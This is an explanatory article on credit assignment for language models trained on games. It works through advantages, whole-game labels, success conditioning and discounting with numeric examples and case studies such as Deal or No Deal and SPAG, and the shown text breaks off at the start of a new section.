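# Credit assignment in games: from one win or loss to a judgement of each move and utterance

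## What is the credit assignment problem in a game that only reports who won?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each decision in a series contributed to a result that arrives only after the last one. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to receive more. Games are the standard example. A player of chess, poker or a bargaining game makes dozens of choices and then wins or loses, and the result alone does not show which choices to repeat.

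Two players play a game of forty turns that cannot end in a draw. A turn is one complete action by one player, either a move or an utterance (a message to other players). At turn 11 the first player gives away a valuable piece. At turn 34 the second player overlooks the reply that would have exploited this mistake, and the first player wins. The result is one bit of information, but labelling each of the forty turns as good or bad takes forty bits. The result would also have been the same if the first player had made no mistake.

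### Minsky's question

Minsky (1961) gave the classic statement of the problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. He observed that chess, checkers and computer programming have a definite test of success, but that each success depends on a vast number of internal decisions, and asked "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" He quoted Allen Newell, who doubted that a win, loss or draw holds enough information for a machine to learn anything in the time available. Newell wanted each game to provide much more information, so he proposed splitting the task into goals and subgoals and reinforcing the subgoals whenever the program achieved the goal they served.

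Minsky also considered dividing the credit equally, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth of it. He accepted that this works in machines whose parts are independent enough of one another, but thought such machines correspondingly weak at solving problems. As a warning, he described a system by Friedberg that tried to write 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer. It generated a program at random, ran it, and after a success raised the chance that the same instructions would appear in later trials. The system learned some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. A follow-up paper attributed this partly to the machine changing only one instruction at a time, which made its steps too small. Minsky blamed credit assignment, because instructions work in groups and the credit for a working program therefore belongs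 to groups.

Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned at every move, without waiting for the game's result. It compared its direct estimate of the position with a second estimate, made by looking further ahead, and learned from the difference.

Later researchers kept Minsky's name for the problem. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, cite him for it and add that behavioural psychologists call the long delay between an act and its reward the distal reward problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates this temporal problem, which the forty-turn game poses, from the problems of dividing credit among the internal parameters of a neural network and among several agents.

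### Free results, costly judgements

The question became practical for language models once researchers began to train them on games. In self-play, a model produces games by playing against itself or its earlier versions. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a single model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a miniature poker with three cards) and a simple negotiation game. A program applied the rules and scored the ending +1, 0 or −1 and every earlier turn 0. No human had to write problems or mark answers, so only computing time limited the supply of scored games.

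The rules of a game determine who won, but not whether a single turn, such as a promise at turn 9, was wise. A strong human player could go through the transcripts and judge each turn, but this would be slow and expensive, and the player would sometimes be wrong. Another language model could do it faster. *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing self-play methods for relying only on final outcomes. It used GPT-4 to rate a sample of its games, which cost only about 100 dollars per training run. But GPT-4 rated how abstract the reasoning in a whole game was and whether it deepened as play went on. Neither rating measures how much a particular turn changed the chance of winning.

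The problem grows with the number of turns. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models and reports that multi-turn tasks run from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software repair set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. If such a run fails because of one wrong step at turn 3, and training passes the final result back to every turn, dozens of correct later steps receive the same penalty as the mistake. Zhang points out that credit must then also be assigned to the tokens within each turn, but the definitions below assign it only to whole turns.

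### Position, policy, value, advantage

A position, written *s*, is everything that bears on the rest of the game at a given turn, including the conversation so far. Textbooks call it the state. It can include more than the transcript, and Zhang proves that the difference matters. The proof can be illustrated with a card game. A player looks at a card, which is red or black with equal chance and is not recorded in the game's log. The player bids high on red and low on black, and wins every time. The log is consistent with two possible rules. Under the first, a high bid always wins and a low bid wins only on black. Under the second, a low bid always wins and a high bid wins only on red. On average, the high bid is better than the low bid by half a win under the first rule and worse by half a win under the second. More logged games will not help as long as they omit the card.

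A policy π gives the probability π(*a* | *s*) of each action *a* in each position *s*. Here the policy is usually a language model, and an action is a whole move or message. The outcome *R* is one player's final result, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so the expected outcome is that player's probability of winning.

The value of a position is the expected outcome if play continues from there under a stated policy:

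V(*s*) = E[*R* | *s*]

E is the average over all the ways the rest of the game could go. That average depends on how both sides will play, so the same position can have different values against different opponents. In self-play, the model's opponent is either itself or an older version of itself.

The action value is the expected outcome after a particular action in that position, with play then continuing under the policy:

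Q(*s*, *a*) = E[*R* | *s*, *a*]

The advantage is the difference between the two:

Adv(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

(Most papers write the advantage as A, but the example game below uses that letter for something else.) The value of a position is the average of its action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action: V(*s*) = Σ π(*a* | *s*) Q(*s*, *a*), summing over the possible actions. Advantages weighted the same way therefore add up to zero in every position, so an action can have a positive advantage only if the policy might have chosen a worse one.

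Schulman and colleagues interpret the advantage as a measure of whether an action is better or worse than the policy's default behaviour. The advantage is a natural score for a turn because weighting updates by it raises an action's probability exactly when the action beats the average. This weighting also keeps the random variation in the updates almost as low as possible. But they note that nobody knows the true advantage in practice, so a training method has to estimate it.

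### What DPO and KTO take as input

Two common ways of training a language model use labelled text rather than numerical advantages, so each turn's score has to be converted into a label. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. In a game, the prompt is the position as the model sees it, and the responses are two turns the player could take there, *a*⁺ (chosen) and *a*⁻ (rejected). If the label is right, Q(*s*, *a*⁺) > Q(*s*, *a*⁻).

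Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs a set of such pairs and a reference model, a fixed copy that the trained model should stay close to. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, which is to sample two responses to each prompt from the reference model and ask people which they prefer. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The input does not include how much better the chosen response is. Needing two responses is awkward for games, because a finished game contains only one action at each position, so the alternative has to come from another source.

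Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), introduced in *KTO* by Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), again uses a reference model but learns from single responses to prompts, each marked desirable or undesirable, rather than from pairs. The two marks need not be equally common. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO still beat DPO after the researchers discarded up to 90 per cent of the desirable examples and gave the rest more weight to compensate. In another test, they trained a Mistral model on only one response per prompt. Its answers won 63.1 per cent of comparisons with the dataset's own target answers, against 60.0 per cent for DPO, but each figure has a margin of nearly four points, so the difference could be chance. These tests used chat and reasoning data, so they do not show how well KTO works on games. A game log does suit the format, because each turn is a single response to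 a position, but the turns still need marks. The game's result could supply them, though it may not reflect the quality of each turn.

### A game small enough to solve

In a real game we can't calculate the true advantages, so it is hard to tell a good method of assigning credit from a bad one. We can calculate them in the example game because it has only two turns and known probabilities. One player makes both choices, and the probabilities already include the effects of the opponent and luck.

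At turn 1 the player chooses S (sound) or R (rash), and the game moves to a good or a poor position. At turn 2 the player chooses A (accurate) or B (blunder), and the game ends in a win or a loss. The policy picks each available action half the time.

| Turn | Position | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | S | Good position with probability 0.8, poor with 0.2 |
| 1 | Start | R | Good position with probability 0.4, poor with 0.6 |
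| 2 | Good | A | Win with probability 0.9 |
| 2 | Good | B | Win with probability 0.5 |
| 2 | Poor | A | Win with probability 0.5 |
| 2 | Poor | B | Win with probability 0.1 |

We can calculate the value of each position by working backwards from the end of the game. In the good position, the player wins with probability 0.9 after A and 0.5 after B, and picks each half the time, so the value is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. The same calculation for the poor position gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30.

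We can use these two values to calculate the action values at turn 1, which are 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.62 for S and 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.46 for R. The value of the starting position is the average of these action values, 0.54. Subtracting each position's value from its action values gives the advantages.

| Position | Value | Action | Action value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.54 | S | 0.62 | +0.08 |
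| Start | 0.54 | R | 0.46 | −0.08 |
| Good | 0.70 | A | 0.90 | +0.20 |
| Good | 0.70 | B | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Poor | 0.30 | A | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Poor | 0.30 | B | 0.10 | −0.20 |

A method of credit assignment should recover the values in the last column. The action value is not a good score for a move, because a blunder in the good position and an accurate move in the poor one both leave the player with a 0.50 chance of winning, even though the blunder lowered the player's chance by 0.20 and the accurate move raised it by 0.20.

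These answers hold for a policy that tosses a coin at each turn, and they can change if the policy changes. Suppose the player learns to choose A every time at turn 2 but still tosses a coin at turn 1. The good position is then worth 0.90, the poor one 0.50 and the start 0.74. S and R keep their advantages of +0.08 and −0.08 because the values of the two positions still differ by 0.40. But the advantage of A falls to zero because the player now always chooses it, and the advantage of B drops to −0.40. Labels computed for one version of a model can therefore be out of date for a later version.

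We can also quantify Newell's doubt about how much information a result carries in this game. Someone who saw only the first move and the result of each game could still find out that S is better than R by comparing how often each wins. Their win rates differ by 0.16, and with about 150 games, split evenly between S and R, that difference would be twice its standard error. So few games are enough only because every game begins from the same position with the same two choices. In a forty-turn conversation, almost no position after the opening occurs twice, so there are too few matching cases to average.

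## Why not mark every move of a winning game as good?

The easiest way to judge a move is to label it with the game's result. With these whole-game labels, every turn by the winner counts as good and every turn by the loser as bad. This requires no estimate of a position's value, no replays and no judge, so every turn can be labelled as soon as the game ends. Many of the labels will be wrong, and we can count how many in the example game.

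Suppose the player plays the game 1,000 times and tosses a coin at each turn. On average, the results look like this:

| First move | Second move | Games | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | A | 250 | 205 | 45 |
| S | B | 250 | 105 | 145 |
| R | A | 250 | 165 | 85 |
| R | B | 250 | 65 | 185 |
| All | All | 1,000 | 540 | 460 |

S and A are the better moves, but R opens 230 of the 540 wins (42.6 per cent) and B is the second move in 170 (31.5 per cent). Only 205 wins have no inferior moves, so the other 62 per cent contain at least one that is labelled good. Similarly, 60 per cent of the losses contain a better move that is labelled bad. Over all 2,000 turns, the labels are wrong 720 times, or 36 per cent, whereas random labels would be wrong half the time.

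Preference pairs contain the same errors. Every game begins from the same position, so we can take a first move from a won game as the chosen response and a first move from a lost game as the rejected one. In 49 per cent of such pairs the two moves are identical, so the pair gives no training signal. The chosen move is S and the rejected one R in 0.574 × 0.587 = 33.7 per cent of pairs, and the pair is reversed in 0.426 × 0.413 = 17.6 per cent. Reversed pairs therefore make up 34 per cent of those in which the moves differ. For second moves made from the same position, the figure is only 10 per cent, because A's probability of winning is 0.40 higher than B's, while S's is only 0.16 higher than R's.

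### How bad moves get into won games

Of the 230 wins that began with R, 140 went through the good position, so chance made up for the rash move. In another 75, the player reached the poor position and recovered with A. In the remaining 15, the player reached the poor position, blundered again and won anyway. Selecting games by their result distorts the odds. R leads to the good position 40 per cent of the time, but 61 per cent of the wins that began with R went through that position.

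In real games the other players also make mistakes. In the forty-turn game described earlier, a whole-game label would mark the move that lost the winner a piece as good, because the opponent failed to exploit the loss.

A teammate's help can also make a player's moves look better than they were. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) uses Deal or No Deal, a negotiation game in which two players exchange messages and then divide some books, hats and balls. In the cooperative version, each player's score is the sum of both players' points. Before any training on the game, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.7 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with a human partner, who could suggest which objects to propose. Labels based on the final score would give the model's messages credit for the human's help.

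### Imitating a lucky gambler

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) showed that more games do not necessarily solve the problem. The paper studied models such as the Decision Transformer, which learns to predict a player's next action from the position and the score the player went on to get. To make it play well, a user asks for a high score, and the model imitates the games in its data that reached that score.

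Their simplest example is a gambling game with one turn and three actions. One action always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose money on average. One of them pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The data come from a player who picks each action equally often. Among the games that paid exactly 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used this gamble. A model that imitates those games therefore averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17, while the safe action alone would earn 1 every time. Even unlimited data would not fix this, because selecting the games that paid 1 leaves out every game in which the gamble lost.

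Paster and colleagues proved a general version of this. Imitation reliably reaches its target score only if knowing the score would not change the chance of each response the environment can make to the player. The example game doesn't meet this condition, because knowing the score raised the chance of R from 40 to 61 per cent.

Their remedy, ESPER, gives each game the average score of similar games instead of its own. The researchers train a neural network to sort the games into groups whose labels don't help a second network as it tries to predict the environment's next response. The labels should then reflect how the player behaved but not luck. ESPER trains the player on the average score of each group. In the gambling game, a group might hold all the games with the same action. The lucky gambles then get a score of −2.5, so a request for a score of 1 produces the safe action.

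They also tried Connect Four against an opponent that played perfectly except for a 20 per cent chance of not using the rightmost column when it should. Half the data came from a nearly perfect player and half from one that only stacked pieces on the right, relying on the opponent not to block. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, ESPER averaged 0.99. Ordinary imitation did worse, but it is unclear by how much, because the paper's main results table gives 0.8 and its text gives at most 0.2. The results for a shortened version of the puzzle game 2048 are more consistent. ESPER reached the goal 81 per cent of the time and ordinary imitation 57 per cent, and ordinary imitation did no better with the full 5 million frames of data than with a twentieth of them. However, ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the environment responds, and its training can be sensitive to the settings.

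### Why imitating wins can still improve a player

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) makes the strongest case for learning from results alone. It analyses success conditioning, a procedure that plays many games, keeps the successful ones, and trains the policy to choose each action as often as it occurs in them. Developers of language models do much the same when they sample many answers, keep the ones that pass a test, and fine-tune the model on those.

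By Bayes' rule, the share of an action among the successful games that pass through a position is

π₊(*a* | *s*) = π(*a* | *s*) × Q(*s*, *a*) / V(*s*)

So exact imitation multiplies each action's old probability by the ratio of its action value to the value of the position. Actions better than the policy's average become more likely and worse ones less likely, even though no values have been estimated.

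If the player imitates its won games, the probability of S at turn 1 of the example game rises from 50 per cent to 0.5 × 0.62 / 0.54 = 57.4 per cent. The probability of R falls from 50 per cent to 42.6 per cent, which is also the error rate given above. A large share of the moves in won games are bad, but the player made bad moves even more often before, so imitating the wins is still an improvement.

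The size of the improvement depends on what Russo calls action-influence, which measures how much the player's random choice of action affects the chance of success:

I(*s*) = Σ π(*a* | *s*) × (Adv(*s*, *a*) / V(*s*))²

He proved that in every position this number equals the relative gain in the chance of success from changing the policy at that position and then playing on as before. He also proved that it equals the size of the change in the policy at that position, Σ (π₊ − π)² / π, which statisticians call the chi-squared divergence.

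We can check this at turn 1. The advantages are +0.08 and −0.08 and the value is 0.54, so the action-influence is (0.08 / 0.54)² = 2.2 per cent. With the new probabilities, the chance of winning is 0.574 × 0.62 + 0.426 × 0.46 = 0.552, which is 2.2 per cent above 0.54. Both probabilities moved by 0.074, and 2 × 0.074² / 0.5 is again 2.2 per cent. The other positions have more room for improvement:

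| Position | Better move | Its probability before | Its probability after | Action-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | S | 50% | 57.4% | 2.2% |
| Good | A | 50% | 64.3% | 8.2% |
| Poor | A | 50% | 83.3% | 44.4% |

If the policy changes in all three positions at once, the player's chance of winning rises from 0.54 to 0.637, so training on the labels still improves the player even though they were wrong for 36 per cent of turns.

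The improvement can also be tiny. Russo gives the example of a two-armed bandit, where a player chooses once between two slot machines that pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. A player who chooses at random succeeds half the time. After success conditioning, the player chooses the better machine 50.5 per cent of the time, and the success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always choosing the better machine would give 0.505, so one round achieves only 1 per cent of the possible improvement. In his account, exact success conditioning does not make the policy worse, but it can fail by barely changing it.

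Repeating the procedure helps, but slowly. Brun and Sun (2026) proved in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, under fairly mild conditions, the repeated procedure converges to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy already took. By their formula, the bandit player needs 230 rounds to choose the better machine 99 per cent of the time. In the example game, which is easier, five rounds raise the chance of winning to 0.77, compared with 0.82 for perfect play.

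Russo also links the procedure to REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely in proportion to the result that followed. If the player collects new games after every small training step, imitating the wins changes the policy in exactly the same direction as REINFORCE.

### What counts as success

The two papers seem to disagree about whether a model should imitate its successes because they define success differently. In the gambling game, success meant a score of exactly 1. That criterion leaves out how much the player loses when the gamble fails, so an action can do well on it and still be a terrible choice. Russo's guarantee applies when success is an event and our goal is to raise its probability.

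They also judge the trained policy by different standards. Paster and colleagues test whether it reaches the score it aimed for, while Russo tests whether it beats the policy that produced the data. Even the gambling example is an improvement by Russo's standard. Both gambles lose on average and one of them averages −2.5, so the random player must have averaged less than −0.5. Imitation raised that to −0.17. In the example game, a policy that imitates only wins still loses 36 per cent of its games, so it fails by the standard of Paster and colleagues.

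In a game that always ends in a win or a loss, winning is both the criterion for success and the goal. When draws are possible, the two can differ. Suppose a draw is worth half a win, and a player chooses equally often between a sharp move that wins 40 per cent of the time and otherwise loses, and a solid move that wins 30 per cent and draws 60 per cent. The solid move is better, with an expected result of 0.60 against 0.40. But if only wins count as success, the sharp move makes up 57 per cent of the successes, and imitating them lowers the player's average result from 0.50 to 0.49. Russo offers a simple fix, which is to count each game as a success with a probability equal to its score. Half the draws then count, the solid move makes up 60 per cent of the successes, and imitating them raises the average result to 0.52.

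A stricter criterion can work better. Russo simulated a choice among 100 options. Ninety-nine were erratic, averaging 0.5 but often scoring near 0 or 1, and the other reliably scored about 0.9. Keeping only results above a moderately high threshold worked much better than his faithful criterion, because the reliable option often passed and most of the others did not. Very high thresholds did harm because they favoured erratic options, which typically exceed 0.99 about 6 per cent of the time, compared with about 1.5 per cent for the reliable one.

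### Where practice departs from the proof

The guarantee holds only if training exactly reproduces the frequencies of moves in successful games, there are enough games to determine those frequencies, and success is the true objective. A plain win-or-loss game nearly meets the last condition, although a win by unacceptable means, such as a lie that the game does not permit, still counts as a success. The other two conditions are much harder to meet.

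With only ten wins, R outnumbers S at turn 1 in 21 per cent of samples, and imitation then makes the opening worse. With only one win, the example is R 42.6 per cent of the time. Most positions in a long conversation occur once, so the model has to generalise from similar positions, and the proof doesn't ensure that it does so correctly. Russo shows that the chance of success under imperfect imitation differs from that under exact imitation by at most √(*M*Δ/2), where Δ is the extra prediction error on successful games and *M* reflects how far the positions in those games differ from the ones the trained policy will meet. When a model writes text on its own, *M* is 1. In a game it can be larger, because copying a lucky winner's moves doesn't reproduce the luck. In the example game, 78 per cent of wins pass through the good position, but the trained policy reaches it only 63 per cent of the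 time. Even with *M* at 1 and an extra error of 0.02, the bound allows a loss of up to 0.10 in the chance of winning, which would cancel the whole gain from 0.54 to 0.637, though typical losses may be much smaller.

Opponents change too. In *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer*, Tang, Marques and colleagues (2024) give an example in which a player chooses one of two moves and an opponent replies. Either move can earn the top score of 6 if the opponent replies badly, but against the best reply the riskier move earns 0 and the safer one earns 1. In data from random play, both moves appear among the games that scored 6, so imitating those games does not single out the safer move. Averaging the results, as ESPER does, would favour the riskier move, because the random opponent's mistakes give it the higher average. Tang and colleagues instead label each move with the result it would get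 against the strongest reply found in the data. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that these labels are accurate only if the game itself contains no chance.

Self-play often mixes games from several versions of a model, which can make the labels misleading even if the opponents stay the same. Suppose one version always plays R and then A, and wins 66 per cent of its games, while another always plays S and then B, and wins 42 per cent. If we pool equal numbers of their games, R opens 61 per cent of the wins because the better second move, A, always follows it, although S gives a chance of winning 0.16 higher than R whichever move follows. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) found a related problem with goals in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*. They had already shown that imitating successes improves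 a policy with a single goal, but when they pooled data from policies with two different goals and imitated whatever had achieved each one, the results in their example were about 13 per cent worse than those of the original policies.

Training on lost games brings a different risk. Success conditioning discards these games, while KTO and DPO can use them as undesirable or rejected examples. Using them still favours the better opening in the example game, where S gets a good mark 62 per cent of the time and R 46 per cent. But in a position where even the best move wins only a fifth of the time, that move gets four bad marks for every good one. If training pushes down every move of a lost game, it can make the best move less likely too and shift probability to untried moves. Exact success conditioning can't do this, because it never gives probability to a move that the old policy never made.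 The reference models in KTO and DPO limit how far the policy drifts, but they do not restore Russo's guarantee.

Liao and colleagues found that training on crude whole-game labels raised a model's negotiation scores, but they found no sign that it had learned high-level negotiation tactics. In each of up to ten rounds, two copies of GPT-3.5 played 500 games of Deal or No Deal, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on every dialogue with an above-average score. In self-play, the average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 when each player kept its own points and from 0.7 to 12.1 in the cooperative version. With human players, scores rose from 0.8 to 4.9 and from 4.6 to 11.6 respectively. At first only 6.8 per cent of games ended in a valid agreement, but after training more than 90 per cent did. Both players got nothing without an agreement, so a coherent proposal made a great difference to the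 score. Russo calls this condition high action-influence, and it is where whole-game labels work best.

In the strictly competitive version, where one player's gain was the other's loss, the model got better at reaching agreements with itself but did not improve against GPT-4. This fits the warning about changing opponents, but it is not a clean test, because training partly rewarded agreement rather than success. So few games had a positive score that the researchers also kept games with a score of zero if the players had agreed. A direct comparison of whole-game and turn-level labels, like one researchers have made in the hidden-role game Werewolf, is better evidence of how much the cruder labels hurt performance.

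The arithmetic shows why whole-game labels should work less well in longer games. If a policy picks two moves equally often, and one of them wins more often by a margin *d*, the fraction of whole-game labels that are right is about 0.5 + *d*/2. In the example game, this is 70 per cent at turn 2 and 58 per cent at turn 1. In a long conversation, one message might change the chance of winning by only 0.02, and the labels would then be right 51 per cent of the time. They would still favour the better message on average, but it would take about 10,000 games from that position for the difference in win rate to reach twice its standard error, compared with about 150 for the choice between S and R.

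## When is it fair to give later moves more credit?

Discounting adjusts the whole-game label by a single rule, which is that a turn gets less credit the further it is from the end of the game. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, and turn *t* of a game with *T* turns receives

γᵀ⁻ᵗ × *R*

The last turn gets the full result, the turn before it gets γ times the result, and so on. In the forty-turn game described earlier, the winner gave away a piece at turn 11. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, that mistake gets a credit of 0.23, compared with 1 for the final turn. Because γ is positive, discounting can shrink a credit but cannot change its sign, so the mistake still counts as a good move. If we score a loss as −1 and convert the discounted credits into good and bad marks, as KTO requires, we get the same labels as whole-game labelling.

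### Discounting a negotiation word by word

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced the negotiation over books, hats and balls that Liao and colleagues later used to train GPT-3.5. The items are worth ten points in total to each player, but the players value them differently and cannot see each other's values. The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people. It wrote fluent messages but compromised too easily, so they had it negotiate with a fixed copy of itself and learn from its scores. They kept the copy fixed because training both sides made the language drift away from human English.

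After each negotiation, every word that the model wrote received the credit

R(*x*ₜ) = γᵀ⁻ᵗ × (*r* − μ)

Here *r* is the model's final score and μ is the running average of its earlier scores, so a worse deal than usual counts against the words that led to it. (The printed equation also has a summation sign over all the model's words. Taken literally, that would give every word the same credit, which contradicts the stated aim of rewarding actions near the end more strongly.)

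The discount factor was 0.95, and *T* and *t* count words rather than turns, so the discount applies at every word. The human dialogues averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words, or about 50 words. At that length, the first word gets 8 per cent as much credit as the last.

The training raised the model's average score against the imitation model from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10. Against people, its average fell from 4.7 to 4.3, because the share of negotiations that ended in agreement dropped from 76.5 to 67.3 per cent. People often preferred walking away with nothing to giving in to a stubborn opponent, and training against the imitation model had not prepared the model for that. Lewis and colleagues did not compare different discount factors, so we can't tell from these scores whether the discount helped.

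One of their dialogues, from a version of the model that simulated possible continuations before choosing a message, shows what the discount can miss. Only the two hats were worth anything to the model, at five points each. It began by asking for everything except the ball, and the human refused. It then asked for just the hats, the human agreed, and the model thanked them and collected all ten points. Lewis and colleagues interpret the opening demand as feigned interest in worthless items, which the model could later give up as a concession. If we apply their formula to this dialogue, counting only the words, each word in the opening demand gets between 15 and 25 per cent of the credit given to the last word. Each word of thanks, written after the human had already agreed, gets at least 90 per cent. The human might have given up the hats without the bluff, but the formula would assign the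 same credit whether or not the bluff helped.

### Adversarial Taboo

Cheng and colleagues (2024) discounted whole turns instead of words in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*. Their method, SPAG, trains a model on a word game called Adversarial Taboo, which it plays against a copy of itself. The attacker knows a secret target word and tries to get the defender to say it unknowingly, but loses by saying it first. The defender can win by announcing a correct guess, but loses if the guess is wrong. If nobody wins within the turn limit, which was five turns per player in the self-play games, the game is a tie. A program decided the result by searching the messages for the word and its other forms, such as plurals.

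The researchers wanted later turns to have more weight because these turns are more closely related to the defender's guess or mistake, which has a larger effect on the result. They therefore gave each turn 0.8 times the credit of the same player's next turn, and scaled the credits to add up to 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. If each player takes *T* turns, the winner's share for turn *t* should be

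(1 − γ) γᵀ⁻ᵗ / (1 − γᵀ)

The paper prints γᵀ⁺¹ instead of γᵀ in the denominator, and the revision of January 2025 still does. With that exponent, the shares in a five-turn game add up to only 0.91:

| Turn | Weight before scaling | Share with exponent *T* | Share as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
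| 5 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Total | 3.36 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The printed exponent would be right if the turns were numbered from 0 to *T*. This error reduces every credit in a game by the same factor, so the last turn still gets about two and a half times as much credit as the first.

To turn these credits into advantages, Cheng and colleagues start from a standard estimate, which is the reward for a turn plus the change in the value of the position. They then set the value of every position to zero, on the grounds that two copies of the same model are equally good players. This could be a fair assumption at the start of the game, if both roles have the same chance of winning. It is a poor one later on, because a defender who has already worked out the word has almost won. The change in value is also the only part of the estimate that could show which turn altered the odds. Without it, a turn's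 advantage is simply its discounted share of the result. (The paper's signs for the defender also conflict. If we combine the formulas in its two appendices literally, a winning defender gets negative advantages, which is presumably a slip in the notation.)

Cheng and colleagues found that negative advantages could make training unstable and damage the model's general language ability, so they trained the attacker only on games it won and the defender only on games it won. Tied games get zero credit, so the model doesn't learn from them. SPAG therefore imitates wins, with extra weight on late turns, and also rewards bad moves in won games. Two further terms in the training objective keep the model close to its previous version and preserve its ability to follow ordinary instructions.

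Dropping lost games also undermines the reason for the discount. If the defender loses by blurting out the word, that blunder decided the game, but only the attacker's questions get credit, and the defender never learns from the blunder.

In one sample game, from before the self-play training, the target word was "panda". The attacker's first clue described a black-and-white creature native to China, which almost gives the word away. The defender asked twice for more clues and then guessed correctly. These three moves get 0.26, 0.33 and 0.41 of the credit, so the guess gets the largest share, but the two requests together get 59 per cent. The attacker's careless first clue gets no penalty because SPAG does not use lost games. If it did, the discount would make the penalty for that clue the smallest of the attacker's three.

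### What SPAG's results measure

Cheng and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B first on games played by GPT-4 and then on three rounds of self-play. On eight benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge, the geometric mean of the scores rose from 49.2 to 52.6 for LLaMA and from 54.2 to 56.8 for Baichuan. Imitating GPT-4 accounted for about one point of each gain. The models also won more often against GPT-4 after each round of self-play.

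Some of the remaining gain could come from the ordinary instruction data mixed into the training. Imitation models trained on more of this data, without self-play, scored 51.2 and 55.8. Models trained with one round of SPAG scored 51.7 and 56.1, at most half a point higher, and two more rounds increased the scores further.

These results reflect the whole method, including the game, the imitation of GPT-4 and the selection of won games. The researchers varied the amount of game data and the weights of several terms in the training objective but kept the discount factor at 0.8, so the same gains might have appeared if every turn had received equal credit.

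### When distance from the end is a good guide

Daley, Machado and White (2024), in *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning*, trace the idea behind discounting to a 1984 statement by Richard Sutton that recent actions should get more of the credit for a reward. They consider this reasonable for a learner that knows nothing about its environment, because causes and effects are often close together in time. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that chance and later choices make an outcome vary more the further it is from the action. A discount can therefore be useful even if early turns matter as much as late ones, because the result contains less information about the early turns.

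In some tasks, an action's distance from the outcome is the best available guide to how much credit it deserves. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) describes a task called Shortcut on which a more sophisticated method struggled. The method scores an action by how much more likely it becomes once the outcome is known. It did not account for how quickly the action led to the outcome, which was what mattered on Shortcut.

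The assumption that later moves deserve more credit can also fit Adversarial Taboo. In another sample game, the attacker asked what property keeps a ball moving in the same direction, and the defender answered "momentum", the target word. The attacker won with that last question, while the opening question about physics did little more than set the subject.

In the example game, the second move matters more than the first, with advantages of ±0.20 compared with ±0.08, so it makes sense to give it more weight. Discounting does this. With a discount factor of 0.8 and credits that add up to 1, the first move gets 0.44 and the second 0.56. But in 105 of the 540 wins, the player opens with S, blunders with B and wins anyway. The blunder then gets more credit than the sound opening, even though S raised the chance of winning by 0.08 and B lowered it by 0.20.

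The discount does help in the 165 wins that began with R and continued with A, where the better move came second. Over all 1,000 games, whole-game labels are wrong for 42 per cent of first moves and 30 per cent of second moves. Weighting each label by its credit lowers the error rate from 36 to 35.3 per cent. The improvement is small because every game has two turns, so S and R always have the same weight. The discount makes the player learn more slowly from first moves and faster from second moves, but it doesn't help the player tell S from R or A from B.

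Now suppose the second move matters much less. In the good position, A wins with probability 0.72 and B with 0.68, and in the poor position the probabilities are 0.32 and 0.28. The two positions are still worth 0.70 and 0.30, so S and R keep their advantages of ±0.08, but those of A and B shrink to ±0.02. The opening is now four times as important as the second move, but the discount still gives it 0.44 of the credit. A negotiation can work like this if an early promise limits every later offer.

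Some mathematical results favour recency, but for a different use. Daley and colleagues studied temporal-difference learning, in which a program estimates each position's value and learns from surprises, which are differences between what it expected and what it then observed. They proved that methods which never give a later surprise more weight than an earlier one converge to the correct values. In a simple counterexample, a method that skipped the immediate surprise and learned only from the next one moved further and further from those values. Here, an early move that changes the odds can cause a surprise straight away, so it can get credit long before the game ends. Lewis and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues instead discount a single result that arrives at the end, and the proofs do not show that this gives each turn the right credit.

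### A push towards shorter games

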